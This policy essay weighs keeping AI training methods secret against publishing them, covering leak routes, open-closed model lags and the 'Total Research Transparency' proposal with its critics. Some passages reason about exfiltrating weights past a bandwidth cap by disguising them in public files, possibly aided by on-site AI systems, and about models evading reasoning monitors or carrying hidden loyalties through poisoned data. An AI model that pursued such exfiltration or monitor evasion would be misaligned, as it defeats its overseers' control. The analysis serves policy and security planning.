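A developer that publishes a finding loses only the lead it would have had until rivals got the finding some other way. If a competitor would have worked out a training method by March, a developer that publishes it in January gives up a two-month lead. Most secrets get out eventually, so the size of the loss depends on how soon this one would have got out, and to whom. For example, a foreign intelligence service may already have a method that a small company has never heard of.

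### Weights and ideas

A developer can guard a model's weights in ways that don't work for ideas. A trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. If the developer's network lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the servers that store the weights, a thief needs 200 days to copy them all. RAND, an American research institute, says a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, whereas algorithmic insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. An insight can leak through a conversation or a visitor's glimpse of a screen.

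Some valuable ideas can be stated in a sentence. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and that training on about 20 tokens per weight makes the best use of a given amount of computing. GPT-3 had used fewer than two. DeepMind published this result, known as the Chinchilla rule after the model that tested it. If the company had kept it secret, a departing employee who knew it could have remembered it and told a rival.

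The size of a model's weights does not protect them once a developer hands them out. In February 2023 Meta released the first Llama model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. Even so, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that companies probably neglect the security of algorithmic secrets more than that of weights.

A rival that learns a single idea rarely has everything it needs to build the model, though. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. They would not need so many experiments if they could simply copy what works elsewhere.

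### How secrets get out

Researchers take what they know to new jobs. In 2021 several of the people behind GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which had trained its first version of Claude by the summer of 2022. OpenAI had published much of how it made GPT-3, so it is unclear how far Anthropic relied on what its founders remembered. People who stay in their jobs also talk. *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that its writer often hears gossip about one AI company from friends at another.

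Rivals can use espionage to get information that people don't share voluntarily. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets for China's benefit, including chip designs and software for training AI. According to prosecutors, he pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers acknowledge that they cannot yet defend against insiders who work with a state's intelligence service.

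A rival can also learn from a model that is on sale. In distillation, it asks the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude, and Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that someone prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out what makes it work so well. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, when about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model. It guesses that distillation can cut the computing a company needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Because a rival can get some of the benefit of a model's recipe from its answers alone, a developer can prevent distillation by keeping the model off the market, but not by keeping the recipe secret.

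Rivals can make the same discovery independently, without a leak. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way for two people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method in 1977 and published it. GCHQ did not reveal its own work until 1997, so for the last twenty years its secrecy hid little more than the fact that Cocks had been first.

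Finally, rivals learn where to look just from knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this with the four-minute mile, which a second runner broke within weeks of the first. Its main example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies built similar models within months.

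Stopping publication can also reveal information to rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A frontier developer that suddenly stops publishing on one topic may give rivals the same kind of clue.

### How far behind are the followers?

No one can directly observe how long AI secrets last. The nearest measurements compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model's score was not significantly higher. If the open model's score must be the higher of the two, the lag is six months.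 The average gap in scores was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to public tests. Closed developers also do not always release their best models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only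 as far as a Claude model almost seven months older.

This narrowing may not continue. Two closed models released in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI did not claim that open models would soon match them. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a different index put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's engine and found it far behind the leading US models. The headline suggests distillation as a possible reason, which would make sense if distillation passes on common skills better than rare ones, but this is speculation.

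The size of the lead also changes over time, which averages don't show. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then the others work out how it did so and close the gap. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level. DeepSeek's R1 followed the first reasoning models by only four months, though it did not fully catch up.

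### Why a lag is not the life of a secret

A follower can lag because it has fewer chips, even if it knows everything the leader knows. Suppose better algorithms make computing three times as effective each year, roughly RAND's figure, and developers also use four times as much computing each year. Effective computing then grows twelvefold a year. If two companies shared every idea but one had a tenth of the other's chips, it would be about 11 months behind, because that is how long effective computing would take to grow tenfold.

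Yet some followers are closer than that. Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5, and it scored 148 on Epoch's index against GPT-5's 150. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about one eleventh as much training compute, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Moonshot must have used more efficient methods than OpenAI used for GPT-5, or relied heavily on distillation. The lag does not show which explanation is right, or whether Moonshot learned any of OpenAI's secrets.

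Training also takes time. Epoch's essay supposes that a rival that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would still need about three months to train its own. Three months of a four-month lag could therefore remain even with complete openness. But the lag is measured from release, and the leader may have had the model internally for months by then. These lags don't show whether a typical secret lasts two months or twelve, but they suggest that its benefits don't stay exclusive for many years.

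### Gains that depend on scale

The same secret can be worth far more to one rival than to another. One study estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which ideas were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed modern components from small models and measured how much more computing the models then needed to perform equally well. Together, all the changes they tested made small models only 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

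They then trained networks of several sizes. The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and this gain grew with scale. A modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM in their smaller runs and 29 times as efficient in larger ones. They extrapolated to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated a gain of 352 times. The Chinchilla rule contributed a further factor of 3.7 and everything else 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360 times. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose gains both depend on scale, made up 88% of the total when measured logarithmically.

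If today's secrets are similar, a leaked recipe would help a large company or a state a lot, but would do little for a group without much computing power. Small groups would also find it harder to discover such ideas themselves, because the ideas look unimpressive in small experiments. Publishing a recipe is therefore less worrying as a way of helping small-time criminals, but the worry about racing remains, since the developers most likely to race have the chips to use it.

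I would be a mistake to lean on this very hard.

The largest network in the experiments had only 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolations, and the study leaves out reinforcement learning and everything developed after 2023. Google and DeepMind published the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, so these were never secrets. "Large scale" here is also no longer very large. A current AI chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish that run in about a year, and a thousand rented chips would take nine hours. A well-funded criminal group could manage that, though most hobbyists could not.

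### The Manhattan Project

Kokotajlo writes in his essay for the AI Futures Project that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, and the history largely supports him. The project's leaders kept it from Congress partly because they feared losing its funding. Officials briefed only a few congressional leaders, and Harry Truman, who had run a Senate inquiry into war spending, learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Meanwhile, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, was giving the Soviet Union a detailed description of it.

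The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. US intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date, and historians often credit spies with saving the Soviet program a year or two. Secrecy failed to protect the design, but the American lead still lasted that long largely because the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors.

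A rival that already has chips could use a stolen AI method within months. It can also query a model that is on sale, which nobody could do with an atomic bomb. In these respects, AI secrets should be harder to keep than the bomb's were. An AI company would also struggle to hide a large project from the public as the wartime army did, because it has investors to impress and cannot censor its employees' letters. But the bomb project is famous for spies who succeeded and were caught, and secrets that hold attract less attention, so the example may overstate how often secrecy fails.

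Differential cryptanalysis, a code-breaking method that the NSA probably knew early, stayed secret for more than a decade. IBM researchers found it in 1974 while designing a cipher that became an American standard, and they kept quiet at the NSA's request. Outsiders did not publish it until around 1990, even though they could study the finished cipher the whole time. But few people knew the secret, and few outside governments were doing this kind of research in the 1970s, whereas thousands of capable people are now looking for better ways to train AI.

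### How many months does a secret protect?

Suppose a developer finds a better training method. Each year there is a 40% chance that it leaks to a particular rival and a 50% chance that the rival discovers it independently. If these risks are unrelated, the secret has a 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% chance of surviving a year. With a leak risk of *L* and a rediscovery risk of *R*, both spread evenly over time, its expected life in months is

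12 ÷ −ln[(1 − *L*)(1 − *R*)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. Here that gives 10 months. A better method may also replace it before it gets out. If it is worthless after a year, the expected protection is 10 × (1 − 0.3) = 7 months.

| Case | Yearly chance of a leak | Yearly chance of rediscovery | Expected life | Protection if obsolete after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 50% | 10.0 months | 7.0 months |
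| Perfect security | 0% | 50% | 17.3 months | 8.7 months |
| Rival that is bad at spying | 10% | 50% | 15.0 months | 8.3 months |
| Rival that is good at spying | 80% | 50% | 5.2 months | 4.7 months |
| Idea that is hard to find | 40% | 10% | 19.5 months | 9.0 months |
| Developer announces the result but not the method | 40% | 80% | 5.7 months | 5.0 months |

The probabilities are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on their exact values. Perfect security keeps the method secret only about seven months longer, because rivals can still rediscover it. Publishing on the first day would give the method to a rival that is bad at spying 15 months sooner, but to one that is good at spying only 5 months sooner. A duty to publish recipes would therefore help ordinary competitors more than a state with a capable intelligence service. If either rival needs another three months to train a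 model, the developer keeps that three-month lead whether or not it publishes.

The last row matters for milder disclosure duties. If news of a result raises the chance of rediscovery from 50% to 80%, the developer loses more than four months of protection, even if it reveals nothing about the method. Companies already accept this loss whenever they announce a new capability to attract customers.

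### What secrecy costs its owner

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) estimates that closing every avenue of espionage to foreign states could take years of extreme effort, and could deprive a country of the multinational talent its leading AI companies depend on.

Companies also protect secrets by telling fewer employees. *AI Security Priorities* notes that RAND recommended letting fewer people access sensitive systems. This makes theft harder but leaves fewer people able to notice a mistake. By the guess in the Redwood Research essay, a technical employee has more than half of the information that the chief executive has and an outside researcher lacks, so the employee would still lack a good deal of it.

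Keeping information from staff can be dangerous, as the Manhattan Project shows. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were storing material in unsafe quantities because the army had not told them enough about it. They did not know that water slows neutrons, so that a much smaller amount of uranium can start a chain reaction. Los Alamos refused to take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the army let Feynman explain the physics, and the army agreed. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it told only one team about a new architecture. The staff who monitor the model's written reasoning might not know that the model no longer had to write its reasoning down.

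## Publishing nearly everything except the weights

If rivals learn many algorithmic secrets within a year or so, and protecting those secrets leaves fewer people able to notice mistakes, a government could guard only the weights. The AI Futures Project proposed this in July 2026 under the name Total Research Transparency. AI companies would make nearly all of their research public almost immediately, including their code, their experiments and training runs still in progress. Kokotajlo, who leads the group, described the idea in Axios' *First look* as transparency about "everything but the model weights". In his 2025 essay, he had proposed much less, opening safety cases and models to outside researchers but keeping the recipes secret.

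The proposal is part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the group gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

### The agreement comes first

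The group designed Total Research Transparency for a world in which the two countries have already agreed to slow down. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure. The whole world then pauses new training runs while governments negotiate for a long time, and training resumes under the transparency rules.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) how the agreement would work between countries that don't trust each other. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones through sales records and electricity use, and move them to data centres that both sides could inspect. The group estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. Each country could also destroy the other's AI computing, but would lose its own if it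 did.

Both countries would then raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Regulators would hold back new algorithms in particular and try to get most of the improvement from more computing power. They would steer companies towards advances that are hard to copy, such as huge libraries of training environments, and away from ideas that anyone could use after reading a paper. Companies would therefore have much less to publish during the period when they were publishing everything.

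### How the data centres would work

Plan A separates training a model from inference (running a finished model to answer requests). Inference data centres would host chatbots and most AI agents. They would accept any request, but only verified model outputs could leave. Research data centres would handle training and experiments. Each would be a campus where several companies own and run facilities. American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices would make sure the companies logged everything they did.

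The logs would go into three databases:

- The opaque internal database holds the weights, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it runs, some training data and some training settings. No human can look inside it, including the company's own staff.
- The transparent internal database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. People can search it directly only from inside the campus.
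- The transparent public database is open to everyone. It records all information that enters or leaves the campus, including every action that researchers take on its computers from outside.

Anyone could request material from the transparent internal database, but the campus would send out only about one megabyte a second in total. People would bid for this capacity in a continuous auction, and a copy of whatever the winners downloaded would go into the public database.

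Members of the public could also buy computing time on the campus, with the same access as a company's researchers. If a university team suspected that a new training method teaches models to hide their reasoning, it could run the method on a half-trained copy of the model and have an AI system search the logs for similar cases. The team would pay for five seconds of outgoing capacity to receive a five-megabyte report, which everyone else could read for free.

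The buyer in this auction pays for information that everyone receives, so an outsider with little money may prefer to wait for someone else to buy it. But the companies would need to take out a lot of material for their own work, and the group expects this to make almost all algorithms public immediately. Findings that only a poorly funded safety researcher wants might take longer to become public.

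### How long would it take to steal a model?

The cap is there to protect the weights. A new architecture might need a few hundred kilobytes of code, which would leave the campus in under a second. At one megabyte a second, the trillion-weight model from the previous section, which takes up two terabytes, would need

2 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 2,000,000 seconds,

or about 23 days. A thief who compressed the weights from two bytes each to half a byte would need less than six days.

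Alexander writes that getting the weights out over the network would take decades. A cap of one megabyte a second would not be enough to ensure this, since it would let out about 630 terabytes in 20 years. He could still be right if a thief could use only a small part of that capacity. Every outgoing file would have a buyer and a public copy, so the thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary code or reports. If disguised weights made up 1% of the traffic, sending out the two-terabyte model would take a little over six years. For that to take at least 20 years, the share would have to stay below about 0.3%.

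The protection therefore depends on people or software noticing hidden data in public files, which would be harder if the AI systems on the campus helped to hide it. It also depends on how many campuses hold the same model. If ten did, and each had its own one-megabyte allowance, a thief could split the file among them and finish in a tenth of the time.

### Three alternatives

The AI Futures Project also describes three stricter arrangements. In filtered transparency, researchers work inside a secure site with American and Chinese auditors. Auditors' reports can leave the site after redaction. Researchers can also leave, and they will remember what they have learned. Algorithmic security prevents this by forbidding researchers and auditors to leave or send out any information. The third arrangement bans AI research that needs large amounts of computing. Governments could enforce the ban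 by inspecting data centres without seeing any code.

| | Total Research Transparency | Filtered transparency | Algorithmic security | Ban on compute-intensive research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Nearly everything except weights and much of the training data | Redacted reports | Almost nothing | No new research to see |
| Who can examine a safety case | Anyone | People inside the site, and outsiders as far as redactions allow | People inside the site | No new safety cases needed |
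| New models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | About 67% | About 47% | About 14% | No new algorithms to leak |

In the first three arrangements, the public could still use frontier models through the inference data centres. Outsiders would have the least control over research under algorithmic security, because they would have to trust the auditors they had sealed inside.

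The percentages in the last row are the group's own guesses, which it calls very rough. They depend on how much progress comes from ideas, such as a better architecture, and how much from large datasets, which are too big to carry away. Even with total transparency, only about two-thirds would leak, because so much of the data would stay in the opaque database. The group's members say they are not security experts and would like experts to produce better estimates, including of how quickly the algorithms would leak.

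The 67% figure has no time period, so a method that leaks in a week counts the same as one that leaks after eight years. The figures also count every advance equally, although a single new idea could help a covert project more than everything else combined.

They do help show why the proposal depends on slowing algorithmic progress. Suppose algorithms become *G* times more efficient over some period, and a covert project obtains a share *f* of that progress, measured logarithmically. Its algorithms then become *G*ᶠ times more efficient. The table compares five years at roughly today's pace with five years of much slower progress.

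| Progress in algorithms over five years | 67% leaks | 47% leaks | 14% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year (243 times in total) | 40 times | 13 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.2 times a year (2.5 times in total) | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |

At today's pace of algorithmic progress, a covert project would gain 18 times as much from total transparency as from algorithmic security. If regulators held progress to 20% a year, the project would gain only about 1.6 times as much. The 20% rate is hypothetical, but the difference is large enough that the argument for publishing everything seems much weaker wherever regulators cannot slow algorithmic progress.

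### Bad regulation or covert projects

More transparency helps covert projects but should also improve regulation. The AI Futures Project prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Regulators would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, whether to allow a new architecture, and whether to believe a company's safety case. If research stayed secret, the only technical experts with up-to-date knowledge would work for the regulated companies. Governments could consult rival companies, which would gladly report a competitor's recklessness, but all of them would be biased against rules that restrict the whole industry.

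The group also expects publication to make cheating harder. A company planning a forbidden training run might guess what a few overworked auditors would check, but it could not predict every analysis the public might run on its logs. Planned Obsolescence adds that regulators would not need to write a precise rule for every case, since outside experts could point out when a company violated the spirit of a general principle.

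The group worries less about covert projects because they would have few chips. According to Alexander, the group calculated that a project using the untraced 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Some of the most valuable algorithms also help large projects more than small ones, as the previous section explained.

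This is a reasonable way to choose, but it assumes that better information leads to better decisions. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls Plan A the best blueprint anyone has published but argues that its weakest part is human conduct. Regulators could have all the evidence and still decide badly because they were afraid, tired or ambitious.

### Krier on property and invention

Séb Krier, who leads work on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, made nine objections to Plan A. The AI Futures Project answered each in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026). The group accused Krier of misrepresenting the plan, and readers replied that several of the supposed misrepresentations were ordinary disagreements.

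Krier argued that forcing companies to publish their algorithms would weaken property rights and discourage them from inventing new ones. The group agrees that it would reduce the incentive and says this is intended. (An earlier section explained why some incentive might remain.) The reply is consistent with Plan A, which is intended to result in fewer new algorithms. But it does not answer the property objection, since a company that spent billions of dollars on research under the old rules would lose much of its value under the new ones. The group concedes that its policies would cut companies' profits dramatically in the short run, but does not discuss compensation there.

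He also cited Epoch AI's finding that algorithms have become less important relative to computing power since about 2018, and argued that the public would therefore gain less from seeing them. If he is right, covert projects would gain less too.

He thought it was misleading to present the plan as close to open source when it bans the release of weights. The group replied that people value open-source software because they can inspect it, and that training code and data are easier to inspect than a huge collection of numbers. Weights are also easier to misuse, because removing the safeguards from a finished model takes far less computing power than training a new one from published code.

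A reader thinking about how to audit today's models disagreed. He said he would rather have the weights, because more of the existing techniques work on weights alone. The group then admitted that its argument had been somewhat misleading, since most of the training data would sit in the opaque database. This also weakens its claim that total transparency would practically eliminate hidden loyalties, because someone could place harmful examples in data that no human may read, and outsiders would have to rely on AI systems to find them. Researchers could still test the model inside the campus and learn a good deal about the weights without taking a copy.

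### Krier on state power

Krier also worried about giving so much power to governments. He argued that repression has usually come more from states than from companies, and that monitoring devices in every data centre would be very useful to an authoritarian ruler. Moving power from AI companies to officials would not solve the problem of concentrated power.

The AI Futures Project replied that the US government already has most of this power. The president can direct companies under the Defense Production Act or block a model with export controls, and the public may never learn why. Under Plan A, the public and foreign governments would see the same evidence as American officials. But one reader pointed out that a president who uses those powers faces political consequences and may lose in court. Permanent monitoring equipment would make interference easier.

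*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, welcomes public knowledge of how companies train AI, but objects that governments would be able to read nearly everything that passed through the inference data centres, including customers' conversations. As 1a3orn describes the plan, providers could promise not to keep those conversations, but only on computers equivalent to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips worldwide. A weaker promise would cover the equivalent of 100 million more chips, and as many as 100 billion would be covered by none.

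Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to wider fears of surveillance by arguing that the rules mainly cover specialised chips costing around $40,000 each, so nobody would need a licence for a laptop. That addresses concerns about personal devices, but not about conversations with AI services. Kokotajlo told 1a3orn that Plan A would still work with much more private use and without the ban on open weights. If so, a government could require companies to publish their research without monitoring their customers as closely as Plan A proposes.

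### Would either country agree?

Krier thought the politics naive, particularly the idea that the Chinese public would be able to see what its regulators were doing and why. The AI Futures Project answered that China would accept a deal because it is losing the race and will realise how dangerous that is. 1a3orn was less sure, arguing that the United States may have an eight-month lead in AI, but China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else. A confident rising power, 1a3orn argued, may not believe it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history to survive. Kokotajlo conceded that this would undermine the argument that China would want a deal, but noted that the United States would have more reason to want one if China caught up.

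American politics could be as difficult. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts decide property claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. The AI Futures Project itself expects the leading companies and large parts of the executive branch to dislike total transparency. Planned Obsolescence supports the idea but says that the government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the country would lose much of its lead over China. It expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

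Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the group paid to criticise its drafts, thought Plan A gave too little attention to domestic politics. He argued that a treaty would last longer if it grew out of existing national laws, and that governments could use an agreement imposed from above to strengthen their power at home. He also complained that readers cannot tell which parts of the scenario the authors want and which they included for realism. Kokotajlo has since moved partly towards Ngo's view. Rodriguez and Cox report that he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match those rules.

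Much of this disagreement comes from different expectations about AI. In Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he would side with the critics if he were sure AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to the plan's supporters if he were sure superintelligence would arrive in 2030. He proposes that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more willing to slow down. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts anyone would honour such an agreement, since people have already passed many supposed red lines with little hesitation.

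### Who decides what is too dangerous?

Total Research Transparency would let both countries see a dangerous experiment, but Plan A gives them no procedure for deciding whether to stop it. 1a3orn quotes an episode set in 2031 in which a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, where an AI keeps learning while people use it. This could be very profitable, but a safety case based on testing a model before release would no longer hold if the model changed afterwards. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other, and eventually both countries ban it.

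International agreements normally include a procedure for settling disputes. 1a3orn's example is the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is supposed to keep the more powerful country from simply getting its way. A procedure would be especially important under Plan A, where the last resort is for each country to destroy the other's computing. During the Cold War, radar could show whether missiles were coming, but experts would have to judge whether an AI experiment was dangerous, and they often disagree. A government might also suspect that its rival was using safety as an excuse to damage its economy.

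Kokotajlo replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better proposal. He thought openness would still be a significant improvement on the present, even if countries had to settle each dispute as it arose. He may be right, but a leader deciding whether to sign would want to know what happens when the two sides disagree. 1a3orn suspects the proposal omits a tie-breaking rule because any rule that suited one country would tend to be unacceptable to the other.

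In the continual-learning story, companies all over the world have read about the discovery by the time the presidents start arguing, which the scenario calls a huge gift to any covert projects. By then, a ban would stop only law-abiding developers from using the method. A short embargo on discoveries that either country's auditors considered dangerous would give governments time to decide, though it would also make the system a little less transparent.

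### Publication cannot be undone

One reader of the proposal noticed that people concerned about AI safety argue both for protecting AI companies from hackers and for publishing what the hackers would steal. If both arguments are plausible, governments should be uncertain and prefer policies they can reverse later. Mandatory publication is only partly reversible, because repealing the requirement would not make what companies had already published secret again.

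A mistaken disclosure would become less harmful as better methods replace old ones, but a covert project may need only one method that works. A government can require more disclosure later but can't undo disclosure that has already happened, which seems a good reason to start with filtered transparency. On the other hand, poorly informed regulators could also make an irreversible mistake by approving a system that nobody could control.

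Tom Davidson, another critic whom the AI Futures Project considers constructive, raised a related worry that Mowshowitz calls the "dry tinder" problem. Countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed they could race much faster than before. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that they might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as they would have had without the delay. The plan calls for destroying the new data centres if the deal breaks down, which would eliminate the extra chips but not the published algorithms.

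Some people would restrict publication instead. In a discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposed that only researchers with security clearances should learn about advanced methods, with Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. He thought this would slow the whole field, because so much progress has come from companies giving ideas away, as Google did with the Transformer. Kokotajlo saw some benefit but expected the restrictions to make it harder for the public to judge safety cases. Another participant pointed out that both governments would still learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it without the other knowing. Restricting publication would reduce the number of possible covert projects, but the two best-equipped ones would still be possible.

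### Without an agreement with China

If the United States passed a law requiring total transparency and China did not, outside scrutiny would be the benefit least affected. American researchers could still examine the code, run experiments on the newest models and criticise safety cases, and American courts and legislators would have better evidence. Companies in the United States could also check that their domestic competitors were following the same rules.

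A purely national law would still protect against hidden loyalties, but less well than Plan A. Under Plan A, Chinese monitors would also track the training of American models, so the US government could not easily falsify the record. With only a national law, the executive branch might control the monitoring, and a president who wanted a secretly loyal model could then tamper with the logs.

The benefits for international competition would mostly disappear. American companies would have less reason to race one another for better algorithms, but only they would be disclosing. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay warned that China could then build hazardous designs that American regulators had rejected. The American lead would also shrink. If it is eight months, as 1a3orn estimates, and a Chinese company needed three months to train a model from a published recipe, the lead might fall towards three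 months, although a chip shortage could keep it longer.

Kokotajlo argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. This is a reasonable argument for the United States to regulate first, but it also implies that Chinese developers would make good use of published recipes. A law that required publication without slowing research would give them more to copy.

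Without a deal, Plan A's safeguards against leaks would also be missing. The group can tolerate leaks partly because, under the deal, covert projects would have 1.5% of the world's AI chips and regulators would hold back new algorithms. With no deal, the published recipes would reach an entire national industry, and algorithms would presumably keep improving at about the present rate. The first row of the earlier table would then be closer to reality than the second.

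Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says in comments quoted by Mowshowitz that Plan A should remain useful even if governments carry it out only partially or badly. He considers verification and very strong transparency its core. A national law could provide much of the transparency but could not verify what China was doing. The AI Futures Project says that Plan A does not require total transparency and is compatible with looser versions. If the United States had to act alone, filtered transparency would provide more benefit relative to what the country gave away, because evaluators could still publish their reasoning about safety without companies having to hand their recipes to foreign competitors.

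## Disclosing general parameters but not the recipe

A country acting alone could also require less than Total Research Transparency. Developers would publish general parameters, their main research results and a redacted safety case, but keep the recipe inside the company, where a regulator could inspect it. Outsiders would learn what a developer had built and what had gone wrong with it, but a foreign competitor would still have to work out how to build it.

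### What each audience would receive

The table shows one version of this duty, which combines ideas from several published proposals. The bands and deadlines are examples, and a legislature could reasonably choose others.

| Item | Public | Vetted researchers | Regulator | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | One significant figure, in the quarterly report after the run ends | Same as the public | Planned total before the run; exact total within 30 days of its end | Shows the size of the effort and gives attackers nothing |
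| Amount and kinds of data | Number of tokens within a factor of three, and general kinds, in the same report | Any hazardous kinds, such as data on pathogens, in the same report | Sources and mixture, on request | Hazardous data can give a model dangerous skills, but the full mixture is part of the recipe |
| Model size | Within a factor of three, in the same report | Same as the public | Exact size within 30 days of the end of the run | Reveals little about danger, but helps officials check other figures |
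| Start and end of major runs | Quarter only, after the run ends | Same as the public | Start date 30 days ahead; end date within four business days | Tells officials when to expect a new model without alerting rivals |
| Capability results, including those of internal models | Main scores every quarter; a major new capability within 30 days | Test methods and access to the model, within 30 days | Full results every quarter; a major new capability within four business days | People can't prepare for a capability they have never heard of |
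| Share of research done by AI | A band, such as 10–25%, one quarter late | Definitions and sampling methods, at the same time | Detailed figures every quarter; large changes within four business days | Warns of faster progress, but recent figures could alarm rivals |
| Safety findings | Summary once a fix is ready, or after 90 days | Enough detail to repeat the test, within 30 days | Everything, within four business days | Other developers may have the same fault |
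| Safety case | Redacted version within 30 days of internal deployment | Fuller version, at the same time | Full version before internal deployment | Lets outsiders look for errors in the argument |
| Architecture | Only features that affect oversight, with the safety case | More detail on those features, at the same time | Description before the run; inspection at any time | Overseers need to know whether their methods still work |
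| Code | Nothing | Nothing | Inspection on the company's premises, at any time | Very useful to rivals, but officials may need it to look for hidden loyalties |
| Training settings | Goals and principles the model should follow, at launch | What behaviour the training rewards, at launch | Inspection on the company's premises, at any time | The intended behaviour reveals far less than the method |
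| Weights | Nothing | Monitored use of the model, but no copy | Tests on the company's computers, but no copy | Nobody can take back a leaked copy |

Companies would usually report to the regulator first, because it can act on a warning without passing it to rivals. Most public reports would come out on fixed quarterly dates, since an unscheduled announcement alerts competitors that something has happened, even if it gives few details. Architecture would stay confidential, except for features such as whether a model can reason at length without written words. METR's four companies disclosed this without revealing their designs.

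Much of the table concerns models that a developer uses but has not released. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list questions about a developer's internal models. These include how long models work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the developer has tried to make a model fool its monitors. They count a model already on sale as internal if staff use it for sensitive work such as AI research. A disclosure duty limited to unreleased models would not cover a public model that was writing the training code for its successor.

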